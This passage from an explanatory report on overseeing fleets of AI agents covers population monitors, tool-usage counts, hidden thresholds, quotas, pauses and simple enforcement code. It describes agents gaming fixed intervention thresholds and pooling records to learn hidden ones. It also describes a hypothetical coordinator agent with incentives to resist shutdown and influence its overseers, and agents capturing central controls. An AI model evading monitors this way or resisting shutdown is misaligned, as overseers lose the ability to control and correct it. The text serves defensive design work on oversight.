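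| Complexification | Simple risks combine, or safe parts form an unsafe whole | Every agent passes its own check, but the total is too high |

The list of risks comes from earlier research and two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about a welfare system. It can help a designer decide what to look for, but it does not include estimates of how likely each risk is. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later work.

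### Who can see the whole population

A population monitor needs data on the agents' total effect on the resource and each agent's contribution to it. To anticipate shared failures and contagion, it also needs data on which models and tools the agents use and which agents can reach one another. Nagaraj and Lee propose keeping this information in a fleet register. Two agents with the same permissions are safer as a pair if they run on different models, but reviewing each agent separately would not show this.

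Who can collect this information depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent, so it can inspect and limit the whole system.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. None can test the whole system alone, because none can accurately simulate the others' agents.
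- Agents operate in an open environment, such as the public internet, with no central authority.

In the third situation, no operator has a full view. Reid and colleagues point out that many agents may rely on the same model without any of the organisations deploying them being able to see this. An organisation can limit its own agents and treat unfamiliar ones as untrustworthy, but it cannot control most failures that arise across the whole population of agents.

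Some parties can still observe part of the combined effects. A water authority can measure the aquifer without knowing which pumps are automated. Payment companies can see some of what agents buy. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. A financial regulator could combine such records from several companies, but purchases that agents make through an ordinary web browser might still look as if a person made them.

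### Counting the tools that agents use

Researchers can study agents that nobody oversees as a group by counting the tools available to them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Stein used a language model to sort them by whether they read information, analyse it or take action, such as sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with this sorting 81% of the time. Stein also had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

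Software development accounted for 67% of the tools. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, largely because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. The number of servers with tools that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Between the same two months, the share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62%, so the supply of tools may also be growing less dependent on human programmers.

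These figures show what agents are becoming able to do, much as pump sales might give an early sign of pressure on an aquifer. Because downloads record only installations, they don't measure how often agents use the tools or whether their actions add up to harm. The same browser tool could be used to book a flight or to move money. The data also omit private tools and many hosted online. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

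For finance, Stein proposes tracking four things more directly:

- agents' share of all transactions
- their concentration in particular markets or periods
- correlations in what they do
- early signs of stress in payment systems or markets that can be traced to agents

The first would show whether there were enough agents to matter, and the second and third could reveal that many were acting together. The fourth is the closest to a measure of harm, but someone would have to work out whether agents caused the stress. The study measures none of the four. It is part of a collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England, which could help because financial authorities can request transaction data that a public count of tools does not provide.

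### Live indicators and fixed thresholds

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and the wider financial system. A monitor would track transactions, the agents' dependence on one another, their use of compute and any concentration of power. Software would do much of this monitoring because agents may interact too quickly for people to follow. Trained overseers would have the authority to intervene.

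Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect advanced agents to adapt to fixed thresholds. For example, an agent might slow a burst of transactions just enough to avoid triggering a halt. They recommend changing the measures over time and hiding the exact conditions for intervention, as financial auditors do.

Honest operators can't plan around a hidden threshold, and they may find it hard to challenge a decision to stop their agents. The threshold may also not stay hidden, since 50 agents that pumped at slightly different rates and shared their records could soon learn which rates triggered an intervention. Random inspections would be harder to predict, and publishing the limit on total pumping while keeping the inspection schedule secret would let operators plan.

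The monitor needs a threshold for the combined pumping of the 50 pump controllers, because each one stays below its own threshold without trying to. Keeping the thresholds secret isn't enough when the harm adds up across controllers.

### Quotas, prices, rate limits and pauses

A shared quota limits the total directly. A quota of 5 units a day, or 0.1 for each of the 50 agents, would hold the aquifer steady. Individual shares prevent a race to pump water before the other agents do. But the shares have to shrink as more agents join. If another 50 agents arrived and each also received 0.1, the stock would fall by 5 units a day and the salt would arrive on day 120. An operator could also claim extra shares by splitting one agent into several. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, which would let the authority assign shares to owners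 rather than to agents.

A price works without a forecast for each agent. The flat charge of about 0.17 per unit calculated earlier is more than the 0.10 that an extra unit of water earns, so overdrawing would lose money whatever the other agents did. But a price does not cap total water use. In the heatwave described earlier, extra water would be worth 0.30 per unit, and all 50 agents would start overdrawing at the same time. A quota would still cap the total, though it might deny water to the users who needed it most.

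The right price is harder to set when the harm can't be measured as easily as water. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents that fill a shared database with repetitive information, because the repetition makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An entry that was 95% redundant would cost more than a new, verifiable one. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the charge would need a separate estimate of the information's value for each kind of problem.

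Rate limits give people more time to respond, but they can also make slow harm harder to notice. Halving each agent's overdraft to 0.1 would delay the salt from day 60 to day 120. It would also halve the daily effect on the stock, so the comparison described earlier would need about four times as many days in each group (250 instead of 63). Rate limits are more useful against fast failures, such as a burst of faulty transfers, which remain easy to detect when slowed down.

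Pausing the whole fleet is the strongest response. Tomašev and colleagues would start with higher transaction costs or limits on particular agents, and halt all non-essential activity only in emergencies. Like a veto, a pause needs a safe fallback, such as low pumping, but a false alarm would affect all 50 agents at once.

A pause also has to come before the harm becomes irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm, and that only preventive changes such as removing a dangerous permission or reducing dependence on a shared model can. They reach this conclusion by assuming that detection comes after the irreversible action, and they accept that review would help if it could block the action first. Their conclusion fits an instant transfer of money better than the aquifer, where the stock of water falls for weeks before the salt enters. An operator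 might therefore rely on monitoring for the water but never give the agents permission to make very large transfers.

### Coordinating the fleet without a long-horizon planner

Using an AI coordinator to set and enforce these limits would reintroduce the long-horizon agent that the designer set out to avoid. The coordinator would adjust the quotas to maximise the fleet's total income minus harm at γ = 0.99, so it would account for damage that the individual monitors miss and could save water for droughts. But it would also control 50 sets of pumps, and it would have incentives to protect its position, resist shutdown or influence the people who could change its limits, even if every pump controller were myopic.

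A coordinator that only enforces a limit doesn't need to plan. Suppose people set the limit at 5 units of water a day. When an agent requests water, a program adds the request to the amount already allocated that day and refuses it if the total would exceed 5. The program needs no forecast and has no reward to maximise, so it can be ordinary code that people inspect, not a trained model. The operator should avoid repeatedly replacing it with whichever version produces the best water levels after a year, since that would again select for long-term results.

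Even a simple enforcer concentrates power in whoever can change the limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture central controls and disable them or turn them against others. Dividing control between organisations would reduce this risk. For example, a water authority could set the limit and a different organisation could measure the aquifer, with neither able to change the enforcement program alone. This arrangement is possible when everyone draws on one aquifer that an authority controls, but in an open environment, agents can switch to a service that does not enforce the limit.

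The enforcer doesn't look ahead, so the people who set the limit have to. If a drought cut the recharge from 5 units a day to 2, a fleet that obeyed the old limit would still use up the 600 spare units in 200 days. The authority would need to review the limit every few months, or write a rule in advance that lowers it when less rain falls.
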